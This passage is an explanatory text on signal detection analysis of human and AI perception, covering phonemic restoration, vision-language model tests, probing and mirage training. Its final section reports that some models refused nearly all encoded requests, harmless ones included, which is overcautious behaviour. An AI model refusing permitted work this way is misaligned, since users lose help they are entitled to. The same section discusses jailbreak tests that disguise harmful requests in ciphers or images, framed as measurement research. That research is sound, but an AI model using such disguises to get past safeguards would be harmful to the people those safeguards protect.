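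Warren had removed the sound from every test word, so listeners' reports that the words were intact had two possible explanations. Listeners may have heard an "s" that wasn't there, or they may have been unsure and said the word was intact because words usually are. In signal detection terms, such an experiment measures the false alarm rate (F) but not the hit rate (H).

Samuel made two versions of each word, one with noise replacing a phoneme and one with noise laid over the intact phoneme. The teaching page demonstrates this with the sentence "The soldier's thoughts of the battle made him nervous", in which a burst of noise either covers the "l" of "battle" or replaces it. The listener has to say which version is playing. Answering "intact" is a hit if the phoneme is there and a false alarm if it is missing.

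With invented figures, this is how the added condition separates the two explanations:

| Case | "Intact" when noise covers the sound (H) | "Intact" when noise replaces it (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration and no bias | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Listeners restore the missing sound | 84% | 40% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Listeners answer "intact" more readily | 96% | 40% | 2.0 | −0.7 |

An experiment that used only replaced sounds would produce 40% in both of the last two rows. Restoration makes the damaged word resemble the intact one, so the two become harder to tell apart and d' falls. A greater tendency to answer "intact" raises both rates without changing d'.

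Samuel found that listeners discriminated the two versions less well in real words than in invented ones, which suggests that knowing a word helped them fill in its missing sound. When the preceding sentence made a word predictable, listeners became more inclined to call it intact, which is a change in bias. They also more readily restored hissing sounds such as "s", which resemble white noise more than vowels do.

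This need not conflict with Reicher's experiments, which used a different task. His readers chose between two letters, and did so more accurately when the letter shown was part of a word. Knowledge of words can help people work out which letter or sound belongs in a place and, for the same reason, make it harder to notice that nothing is there.

### Does knowledge change perception or the decision?

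*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows that a change in c can come from perception as well as from decision-making. Word knowledge changes d', which suggests that it changes what people hear. Sentences change only c, so they may change what people hear or only what they say.

One simulation modelled people judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. The simulated tails changed the apparent length by 13%, or about 0.8 cm on a medium-length line. The threshold for answering "long" stayed at 6 cm, so the simulation had no response bias. The tails still changed c, the usual measure of response bias, and didn't affect d', the measure of sensitivity.

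For example, suppose that apparent length has a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, as in the simulation, and that outward tails add 0.8 cm to every line. Long lines then appear 7.8 cm long on average and short ones 5.8 cm, which gives an H of 0.93 and an F of 0.43. An observer who sees the lines correctly but lowers the threshold from 6 cm to 5.2 cm produces the same rates. Both observers have a d' of 1.67 and a c of −0.67.

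Samuel's result for sentences is therefore ambiguous. A predictable sentence may make listeners more willing to answer "intact", or it may make both versions of the word sound more complete. His result for words is stronger evidence of a change in perception, because a constant shift towards "intact", whether in hearing or in deciding, would not change d'. Word knowledge must have made the difference between the two versions smaller or noisier, but the drop in d' doesn't show at which stage of processing this happened.

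Psychologists have argued about that stage for decades. In 1986 James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman published TRACE, which applied the feedback in McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading to speech, so that activation passes from words back to their sounds. Elman and McClelland's 1988 experiment is probably the best-known evidence for this feedback. Listeners compensate for the way one consonant alters the next, so a sound halfway between "t" and "k" seems more like "k" after "s" and more like "t" after "sh". The experimenters ended "Christma–" and "fooli–" with the same ambiguous sound, between "s" and "sh", then played a word that could be "tapes" or "capes". Listeners heard "capes" more often after "Christma–". They were judging the second word, so a bias towards calling the first one "Christmas" can't easily explain their answers. Knowledge of the first word seems to have reached the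 process that compensates for neighbouring sounds.

Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler took the opposite view in *Merging Information in Speech Recognition: Feedback Is Never Necessary* (2000). In their model, Merge, listeners combine evidence from the sounds and the words only when deciding which sound to report. They argued that feedback from words to sounds couldn't improve word recognition, because a system that already makes the best use of the sounds gains no new information from its own conclusions. Feedback would also risk hiding the difference between what a speaker said and what the listener expected.

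Their best experimental support came from Mark Pitt and McQueen in 1998. Pitt and McQueen suspected that listeners in the Christmas experiment were using the likelihood of sound sequences, which listeners could learn without feedback from words. To test this, they used words such as "juice" and "bush", in which the vowel gives little clue to whether "s" or "sh" follows. As Merge predicts, listeners still reported the ambiguous sound that completed the word, but it no longer changed how they heard the next consonant.

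Supporters of feedback could point to other evidence. Samuel had reported in 1997 that restored sounds could produce adaptation, the shift in hearing that follows many repetitions of a real sound. In 2003 James Magnuson and colleagues found a Christmas-type effect with words whose sound sequences favoured the other answer. Norris's side questioned whether such experiments had ruled out every other explanation, and the argument has continued.

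Vision researchers have the same dispute. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that most reported effects of knowledge on seeing were really effects on judgement, memory or attention, or responses to what participants thought the experimenter wanted. One of their tests examined a report that a gap looks narrower to people holding a wide rod. Participants showed how wide the gap looked by adjusting a second gap of the same kind to match it. If holding the rod made gaps look narrower, both gaps would be affected equally, and participants would set the second gap to the correct width. The effect appeared anyway, so it must have come from something other than how the gaps looked.

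Gary Lupyan, in one of the replies, objected to dismissing effects as "just" attention or "just" memory. He and Emily Ward had found in 2013 that hearing an object's name increased people's sensitivity (d') to a picture of it that had been suppressed from awareness. A higher d' is hard to explain as a change in answering habits. Firestone and Scholl could still attribute it to attention, which they regard as selecting what perception works on, much as turning one's head does. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as perception.

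Wherever the interference occurred, Samuel's listeners perceived the sound less accurately in real words, in the functional sense that their answers depended less on whether it was there. Signal detection analysis can establish that much for an AI model too.

### Do two photographs show the same animal?

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on pairs of wildlife photographs. The models had to say whether both photographs showed the same individual animal, which field biologists can tell from a zebra's stripes or a leopard's spots. Half the pairs in each set matched, so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%. The paper therefore reports d', counting a "yes" to a matching pair as a hit and a "yes" to a non-matching pair as a false alarm.

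On pairs chosen without regard to appearance, d' averaged 0.396 and accuracy 55.8%. The two measures ranked some models differently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a d' of 0.655 and an accuracy of 55.9%, while InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had a d' of 0.568 and an accuracy of 61.2%. The larger model's accuracy is almost exactly what its d' allows with a neutral criterion. With the same criterion, the smaller one would have scored about 63%. If its bias was towards "yes", as it was for 17 of the 18 models, these figures imply that it said "yes" to roughly 94% of matching pairs and 82% of non-matching ones. (This is approximate because the scores combine five collections of photographs.)

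Rayeed and colleagues then varied how much overall appearance helped in judging whether two photographs showed the same animal. They measured the similarity of photographs with DINOv2, an image encoder. In the easy set, matching pairs looked alike, often because they were taken seconds apart, and non-matching pairs looked different. For the hard set, they made non-matching pairs by pairing each animal with the most similar photograph of a different individual, and matching pairs from the least similar photographs of the same individual.

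For 17 of the 18 models, d' was negative on the hard set, ranging from −0.932 to −0.091. These models answered "yes" more often when the photographs showed different animals than when they showed the same animal. No criterion can produce this by itself, because a bias towards "yes" raises both rates together. The answers depended on the photographs but followed the animals' general resemblance instead of their markings, so they don't count as perception of identity.

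This is a severe test, though. A model that relied slightly on the markings and heavily on general resemblance would also have a negative d', so the result doesn't show that the models made no use of the markings. Even MegaDescriptor, a system built to recognise individual animals, had a d' of −0.969 on the hard set. On zebras, its d' was 2.055 for easy pairs and 0.733 for pairs chosen without regard to appearance, compared with averages of 1.346 and 0.391 for the vision-language models.

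The criterion also became more negative as the pairs became harder. As Witt and colleagues' simulation shows, this needn't mean that the models grew more willing to say "yes" on the same evidence. Two different animals in the same pose and lighting may instead provide more of the evidence that the models were using.

### Rare answers and reversed evidence

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models read each text in full, and simple statistics can distinguish the two kinds of text. A classifier that counted words and word pairs reached a d' of 1.73 on chat messages cut to 25 words.

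In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages and then judged them alongside messages by students. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The models' confidence ratings gave more information about their ability to recognise AI text than these hit rates, which suggest they had almost none. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d' between 0.7 and 1.8. It often rated AI messages closer to "AI" than it rated the students' messages, but it seldom called them AI. GPT-5.4 had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.73, so its sensitivity ranged from almost none to moderate.

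The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance. Laubrock found the same reversal in several open models in the main study, using the difference between the two answers' log probabilities as the evidence. On newspaper articles, for example, the d' of Qwen3 8B after its full training was −1.01 with a plain prompt and −1.30 with a chat prompt. As with the look-alike animals, a preference for answering "human" can't explain these figures. Something typical of human writing must have pushed the models towards "AI".

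Few of these reversals would be visible in the models' final answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, an open model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The answer could also depend on the order of the options, as when the base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other. A tester who counted correct answers would learn almost nothing about what these models extracted from the texts.

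Laubrock also checked whether the theory suits language models. Telling an observer that AI texts are common should shift the criterion, c, without changing sensitivity, d'. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, and sensitivity stayed about the same. By Bayes' rule, this change should raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Models that had only learned to predict text shifted by less than this, and most models trained further as assistants shifted by more.

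A criterion can include a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues tested for this in their study of when models choose to act. They asked models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as whether a humidifier would help in a very dry room, and calculated how strongly the situation favoured using the tool on a scale from −3 to +3. They then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant acting. A bias against acting should appear under both wordings, but a bias towards the word "no" should make the model seem eager to act when the question is reversed.

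Of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, four had a strong bias toward "no", equal to 3 or 4 points on the scale, and a nearly neutral threshold for acting. The other twelve were reluctant to act even after the effect of the words "yes" and "no" was removed. Many yes-or-no tests of perception would benefit from removing this effect too. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to say that a visual illusion is present even when the image has been altered to break it. The models also tend to choose the equivalent multiple-choice option, so a bias toward the word "yes" is probably not the only cause.

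### When d' misleads

If an observer gets every altered picture right, H is 1, and both z(H) and d' are infinite. Testers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of "yes" responses and 1 to the number of trials. This keeps d' finite, but its value then depends partly on how many trials the test had.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models can distinguish words a user supplied from words the models produced. Each model received either a pair of words to copy or a single word to which it had to add a second. It then had to classify the second word as external or its own. In the first experiment, the exchange was still in the model's context when it answered, and all six models identified 100% of their own words. Ranjan and colleagues warn that in this situation d' reflects how cautiously a model answers instead of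 how well it discriminates.

In one version of the task, Gemma 3 12B claimed all of its own words but correctly attributed only 47.9% of the supplied words, claiming the rest as its own. With 144 trials of each kind and the usual adjustment for a perfect hit rate, d' is about 2.65, which looks better than either observer in the table of dogs. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, d' would be about 3.3. Because the adjusted hit rate depends only on the number of trials, both d' and c are just restatements of the false-alarm rate. The only real remedy is a harder test in which the model sometimes fails on its own words too.

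In the second experiment, the question came only after the model had gone through a whole list of pairs. Without feedback, the models on average attributed 76% of the supplied words correctly but only 38% of their own. For most models d' was close to zero, so the 76% mainly reflects a tendency to answer "external" rather than memory for what the user had said. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d' of 2.01 on the shorter lists. When the experimenters told Gemma 3 12B after each answer whether it was right, its d' fell to −0.95, so it was systematically swapping the two sources.

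These values come from very short tests. The shorter lists had only five words from each source, so a perfect score on one gives a d' of 2.77 after the usual adjustment. Averaging over 200 lists makes the figures stable but doesn't remove this ceiling, so the gap between Llama and a perfect performer is smaller than the scale suggests.

Some apparent memory failures began as copying failures. In the first experiment, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word from the one supplied in 63% of the trials where it had to do everything in a single reply. If it then called the word its own, that answer was wrong according to the answer key, even though it was correct for the word the model had written.

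Another difficulty is that the usual formula assumes equal spread in the two kinds of evidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small language models answer factual questions and used the average log probability of each answer as evidence that it was correct. In all 42 conditions, the spread for wrong answers was smaller, at an estimated 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right answers.

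When the evidence from ordinary and altered pictures has unequal spreads, d' changes even if only the threshold moves. Suppose the evidence averages 0 for ordinary pictures and 2 for altered ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.67. A threshold of 0 gives an H of 0.88 and an F of 0.50, so d' is 1.2. A threshold of 2 gives an H of 0.50 and an F of 0.02, so d' is 2.0. A tester could mistake the stricter observer for a more sensitive one. Measuring the whole curve of H against F, through confidence ratings or answer probabilities, avoids this error.

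Cacioli also tested whether a model's criterion could be changed through temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved as predicted, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models were no better informed, and they answered fewer questions correctly, with one falling from 59.2% to 33.6%. A higher temperature changes the answers themselves, and the wrong answers it adds are often improbable, which makes them easy to tell from the right ones. In tests of perception, stating a base rate is a cleaner way to move the criterion because it leaves the input unchanged.

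### Samuel's test for a model

Parts of Samuel's design have already been used with speech models. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes a study in which Gessinger and colleagues laid noise over sounds in English words and invented words, or replaced the sounds with noise or silence. They then tried to recover features of the affected sounds from the internal states of two speech models. They recovered more from real words than from invented ones in one of the models, wav2vec 2.0. This resembles restoration, but it shows what an analyst can extract from the model, which may differ from what the model would report.

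*Pardon?* (2026) tests the answers that models give to questions about recordings. In one recording, a speaker asks which city the other likes most, and the reply names Boston. When the city's name was missing from the reply, Gemini 2.5 said that the favourite city was London. The model supplied the missing word, but its answer can't show whether it could distinguish the damaged recording from an intact one.

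A fuller version of the test could use real and invented words that share a sound in the same position, such as the "l" in "battle" and "dattle". The tester makes two recordings of each word, one with noise over the "l" and one with noise in its place, and the model must say whether the sound is still there. Each word also appears at the end of a predictable and an unpredictable sentence, so the tester can calculate d' and c separately for word knowledge and sentence context.

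The same design works for printed text. The tester prints "sour" and the invented word "soub", then covers the "u" with semi-transparent speckle or erases it and puts speckle on the blank paper. Pasting identical patches into both words keeps the visible evidence about the "u" the same. The covered and erased patches should also have the same average darkness, or the model could tell them apart without detecting a letter.

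Several precautions follow from the studies above:

- The noise should be weak enough for the model to succeed fairly often with invented words, but strong enough to cause errors. A d' between 1 and 2 leaves room for a change in either direction.
- Half the questions should ask whether the sound or letter is missing, so that a preference for "yes" or "no" cancels out.
- The tester should record the probabilities of both answers, since a model may say "intact" every time and still rank the recordings correctly.
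- The test needs many different words. With 200 of each kind, the standard error of a d' near 2 is about 0.15, so a difference of 0.5 between real and invented words would be only just detectable.

If d' is lower for real words, knowing the words has made it harder for the model to tell a missing sound or letter from a present one. If only c is lower, the model is readier to answer "intact" for familiar words, but the tester can't tell from the scores whether the familiar word changed the evidence or the threshold. If d' is close to zero for both kinds of word, the noise has hidden too much or the model has misunderstood the task, and the tester should try weaker noise and a few worked examples before drawing conclusions about restoration.

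## Evidence from inside the model and its training

Signal detection analysis can show that a model is poor at telling five-legged dogs from ordinary ones, but not where the failure occurs. The model may never have encoded the extra leg, or it may have encoded the leg but not used it when answering. The first fault calls for a better image encoder, and the second for changes to the language model. To determine which fault occurred, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for every patch of an image and every piece of text.

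### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a list h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(five legs | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some images and test the probe on others. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations contain information about the number of legs, though the model may not use it.

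Researchers change a model's activations to test whether it uses the information in them. In activation patching, they run the model on two images, copy some activations from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run finish. If the second run's answer shifts towards the answer for the first image, the copied activations influenced it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to a small vision network that counts black shapes on a grid. The network represents each patch of the image separately and produces its count from one extra summary token. The two methods often disagreed:

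| Activations | Can a probe read the total count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In one test, Huang and Chang took an image of two shapes and an image of only one of them, and copied the shared shape's activation from the first image to the second. In the middle layers, this was enough to change the answer from one to two, so the activation must have carried some trace of the other shape, although a probe couldn't reliably read the total from it. They checked only 20 pairs of images on a network built for counting, so the test shows that such mismatches can happen, but not how common they are in large models. But *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar result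 for vision-language models, in which replacing the image's activations in the final layers no longer changed the count.

### Probing for mirages

A blind test can't show whether a model ignored an image it received. *Mirage Probes* looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers asked each question with and without its image, and used the blind reply to label the reply given with the image. They labeled that reply mirage-like if the blind reply gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model had said it needed the image when asked without it. They left out cases where the blind reply gave a different answer, because the model could have used the image or produced a different mirage.

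This label is only a proxy for ignoring the image. A model that reads the Grange cartoon carefully will still get a mirage-like label if it would have said much the same without the drawing. A model that declines to answer without an image may still make little use of one when it is provided. The probes therefore learn to predict whether the model would have answered the same way without the image, which depends on the question as well as on how the model used the image.

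To keep the probes from relying on the question's topic, the researchers paraphrased each question four times, then looked for pairs of wordings with the same image and meaning but different labels. The table compares two probes trained on these pairs with a simple classifier given only the words of the reply. Chance is 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
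| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The linear probe beat the word classifier in every row, though by only one to three points in two of them. Some of the data sets were very small, with 18 examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA. When the researchers used all the labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the word classifier beat the linear probe on every benchmark. The wording alone predicted much of the label in that case, so even a very accurate probe would have been weak evidence about the image.

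The difference probe used the change in activations between the runs with and without the image. Its high scores are hard to interpret because the researchers defined the label by comparing the same two runs. In the non-mirage cases, the run without the image ended in a statement that the model needed the image, and the probe may have detected only that statement.

The probes may still be useful in practice. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a test in which they distinguished valid images from blank or unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.90. Using them to block answers cut another model's mirage rate from 74% to 13%, but raised the share of valid questions left unanswered from 9% to 27%.

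*Mirage Probes* also suggests that there are two kinds of mirage. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. This suggestion rests partly on the probes' better performance on VQA-RAD, whose questions reveal little about the answers. For Ovis, reading the question typically made the correct answer about three times as probable on MMMU-Pro but a third less probable on VQA-RAD. However, the probes did not improve when trained separately on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that didn't. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis and does not test it by changing activations.

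### Redrawing the image from activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding probe in *Seeing or Knowing?*. They trained an image generator to redraw each picture from a language model's final-layer activations for that picture, leaving the language model unchanged. The training pictures were all ordinary photographs, so a generator that filled in missing details based on its training should draw animals with the usual number of legs.

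They then used the altered animals from VLMBias, on which the three small models they tested scored close to zero. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The altered number was still present in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. In smaller samples, altered colours, sizes and weights were still present 92% to 98% of the time.

Activations from the last layer come too late to influence the answer, but the model computes them from the image's activations in earlier layers. Information about the extra leg must therefore have been in those earlier layers too, where the rest of the model could use it, so the models' failures can't be due to an encoder that discarded it.

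Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. For counting, the claim that they perceived it is too strong, because it was people who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The models may have kept the shapes of the legs without working out how many there were, just as an image file preserves all five legs without containing a count. In the functional sense, the models didn't perceive the number, since their answers didn't depend on it.

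### Telling a model to use or ignore the image

Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis to measure whether models can control their use of an image. It contains 3,049 examples in which the image contradicts common knowledge. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds the tower. The correct answer is "desert" when the model is told to consider only the image and "cityscape" when it is told to ignore the image. A model gets credit for the pair only if it prefers the correct answer to the other one under both instructions. In a comparison condition, a sentence stating the same false fact replaces the image.

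The table gives averages for six open models. The last two rows show the effects of further training and of steering, which are described below.

| Condition | Right when using the evidence | Right when ignoring it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, image | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Original models, sentence | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |
| Further training, image | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
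| Steering, image | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |

The first row shows that the instruction made no difference in about 85% of examples. Subtracting the pairs in which both answers were right leaves 31% of examples in which the models preferred the image's answer under both instructions, and 54% in which they preferred the usual answer under both. The models followed a sentence much more often than an image, but a sentence states the answer outright, so some of that gap may come from difficulty interpreting the pictures.

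Further training on 1,136 examples about surroundings and similar facts also improved performance on colours and sizes, but much less on counts and weights. Li and colleagues then used activation patching on the trained models to find the layers where the choice between image and knowledge took place. At one of these layers they learned a single direction, u, and fixed how far the activation h extended along it:

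h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

One value of c steers the model towards the image and another steers it towards prior knowledge. Applying this steering to the original models, without any instruction, raised the pair score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering in a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Steering adds no information about the image, so any image-based answers it recovers must depend on evidence that had already reached the steered layer.

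This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because WhatIfVis contains no ordinary images. With only two candidate answers, a model could appear to follow the image by rejecting the usual answer, whatever the image showed. Stricter scoring reduces this problem by requiring the models to produce the exact answers themselves, and steering still raised the pair score from 8.2% to 17.9%. This suggests that the models had some usable evidence they were not using, as does the small gain in CounterCount when Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention to the counted parts. Neither result shows that unused evidence explains most of the errors.

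### Why training leaves room for guessing

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, offers an explanation based on the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. For each example, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. A model that ignores the image must give the same probabilities for every image that comes with a given question. The best it can do is match how often each answer occurs, which gives an average loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. The best model that uses the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains when both are known. The difference is

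H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The conditional mutual information between the image and the answer, given the question, measures how much information about the answer the image adds to the question. When it is small, a model can come close to the minimum loss without using the image.

Suppose that the training data include 100 pictures with the question "How many legs does this dog have?", and that 99 of the dogs have four legs and one has five. A model that ignores the pictures does best by giving "four" a probability of 99% and "five" a probability of 1%. Its average loss, in bits, is

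−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08

A model that reads every picture perfectly has a loss of zero, so learning to read the pictures lowers the loss by only 0.08 bits per question. If half the dogs had five legs, it would lower the loss by one bit.

The saving is even smaller when a model's vision is poor. If the model counts the legs correctly only 90% of the time, using the pictures saves at most about 0.025 bits. The model benefits little from better vision unless it also learns to rely on it, and vice versa.

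The argument shows that guessing can add little to the loss, but not that training will produce a model that guesses. Reading the image still lowers the loss, even if only by 0.08 bits, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* notes that the proof doesn't show which solution training will reach. The paper suggests that the outcome depends partly on the language model already predicting text well when it starts learning to use images.

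Some tasks also leave much more room for guessing than others. When the researchers tested five models on ten kinds of material, images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents but by only one point on the expert medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM. The one-point figure may be too low, because most of the models could write only short answers and Gemini 3 Pro gained about 40 points from the images in Asadi and colleagues' test.

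Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model responds to them. The researchers suppose that when an image is missing, the model therefore answers as if it had the kind that usually accompanies the question. Medical images often enter data sets because they show something abnormal, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so much disease in X-rays and other images that didn't exist.

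### Training a model to decline

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the small network between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown with four inputs. The model should answer when given the right image and decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind or a wrong image of a different kind.

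The overall fall in mirage rates hides a large difference between these inputs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rates were:

| Image supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The trained model still often answered a question about one patient's X-ray when it was given a different patient's X-ray. It also refused 14.8% of questions with valid images, up from 2.6%.

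Further experiments on the same model show which training examples mattered. Training only on valid images raised the overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%, which fits the claim that ordinary training does nothing to discourage mirages. The short answers in the training data may also have contributed, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 92%. A tester who used only blank images could wrongly conclude that this model checks whether it has the right evidence.

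The results give little evidence that the first stage helps. Used alone, it raised the mirage rate in 14 of 15 configurations. In one comparison, the second stage alone had the same mirage rate as both stages together (6%) and refused fewer valid questions (22% instead of 29%). The mathematical guarantee applies to a different version of the first stage, which barely changed the mirage rate in testing.

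TIDE also seems to teach models more about when to decline than about how to read images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47.0% of valid questions correctly before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterwards, depending on the run, and its score on HallusionBench hardly changed. A linear probe on the original model's activations could distinguish valid from invalid images with an AUC of up to 0.83, so the model already had some of the information it needed to decline, but it still answered many questions about invalid images.

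### What written reasoning can show

Probes, patching and retraining usually require a model's weights, so outside researchers can rarely apply them to the strongest models, which are closed. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is often easier to obtain but is a less direct record of what the model did.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model writes that it will look at an image again. They let models reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the image with a similar one with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% when it received the second image from the start, but 34.1% after the swap. When a user sent a new message asking it to re-examine the image, it scored 85.4%, so it could use the new image despite its earlier reasoning.

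A statement that a model is checking the image is therefore poor evidence that it is. But the low score doesn't mean the model ignored the first image. Its reasoning may already have recorded the details it needed, and images don't normally change halfway through an answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models lost little accuracy when they finished half-written reasoning without the image.

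A model's reasoning is more informative when it contains details that can't be guessed from the question. If a model writes "I can see five legs, but dogs have four, so the answer is four", it has probably detected the extra leg and discounted it. A tester who saw only the final answer would miss this, just as GPT-4's final answers to ciphers sometimes didn't show letters that it had decoded correctly. But models also invent precise details about images they never received. To check that the detail comes from the image, a tester can show the model a matching picture of an ordinary dog and see whether its reasoning still mentions five legs.

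## Safety tests in which the request is disguised

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers test whether the models still refuse when part of a request is hard to read. Some tests put the key words in an image, a cipher or ASCII art and leave the rest of the sentence as ordinary text. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge, normally another language model, rates as having produced a harmful answer.

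*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a common explanation for high rates of compliance with disguised requests, that models can decode the disguised words but their safety training doesn't extend to such text. This explanation assumes that the models read the disguised words, but a model could also guess them from context. In a request for how to open a ▒▒▒▒ without its key, the missing word is almost certainly "lock", so a model could answer without reading the blurred word.

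### Nine outcomes

A model may read the hidden part of a request, infer it from the visible words or miss it. In each case it may refuse, give a harmful answer or answer something else, which makes nine possible outcomes:

| | Refuses | Gives a harmful answer | Answers something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the hidden part | The safeguard worked on disguised text | The safeguard failed on disguised text | The model avoided the request, or answered it badly |
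| Infers it from the visible words | The safeguard worked on the inferred request | The safeguard failed, perhaps regardless of the disguise | The model avoided the request, or inferred only part of it |
| Misses it | The model refused because of the format or the visible words | The answer is harmful but fits the hidden request only by luck | The model misunderstood, which looks like safety |

The attack success rate is the sum of the middle column, so it doesn't show whether a safeguard failed on the disguised text or on the visible words. If the judge checks only for harmful content, the rate also includes answers to the wrong request. The other six outcomes count as safe, whether the model recognised the danger or understood nothing.

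A model can look safe because it misunderstands requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that four small open models refused nearly every request in two encodings that they couldn't decode at all. They refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones, but a test with only harmful requests would have given them almost perfect scores. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) uses requests that involve several images to compare models with versions trained to reason. Models that understood the requests better also had higher attack success rates, and the paper concludes that some models appear safe because they fail to understand.

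A trial can also fall between two rows of the table, because a model may make out half the letters of a word and infer the rest.

### One success rate, two conclusions

Suppose that a model gives 40 harmful answers in 100 trials, and that the tester somehow knows how it understood each request. These invented figures include 15 harmful answers that follow reading and 25 that follow inference:

| | Refuses | Harmful answer | Something else | Total |
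|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Infers | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Misses | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The model gave harmful answers to 15 of the 50 disguised requests it decoded (30%) and 25 of the 30 it inferred from the visible words (83%). Its safeguard is much weaker when it has to infer the request. A tester who saw only the overall attack success rate of 40% might miss this difference and conclude that the model decodes disguised requests and then answers them. Training the model to refuse whatever it decodes would prevent at most 15 of the 40 harmful answers, unless the training also made it more cautious about ordinary text.

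If the model had read the disguised request in all 40 cases where it gave a harmful answer, and nothing else had changed, it would have read 75 requests and given harmful answers to 53% of them. The attack success rate would still be 40%, but the main fault would be in how the safeguard handles disguised text.

A low rate can be just as misleading. A model that read only 10 of the 100 requests and gave harmful answers to nine of them would have a rate of 9%. It would look more than four times as safe as the model in the table, although its safeguard failed on 90% of the requests it read.

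### How well models read ASCII art without context

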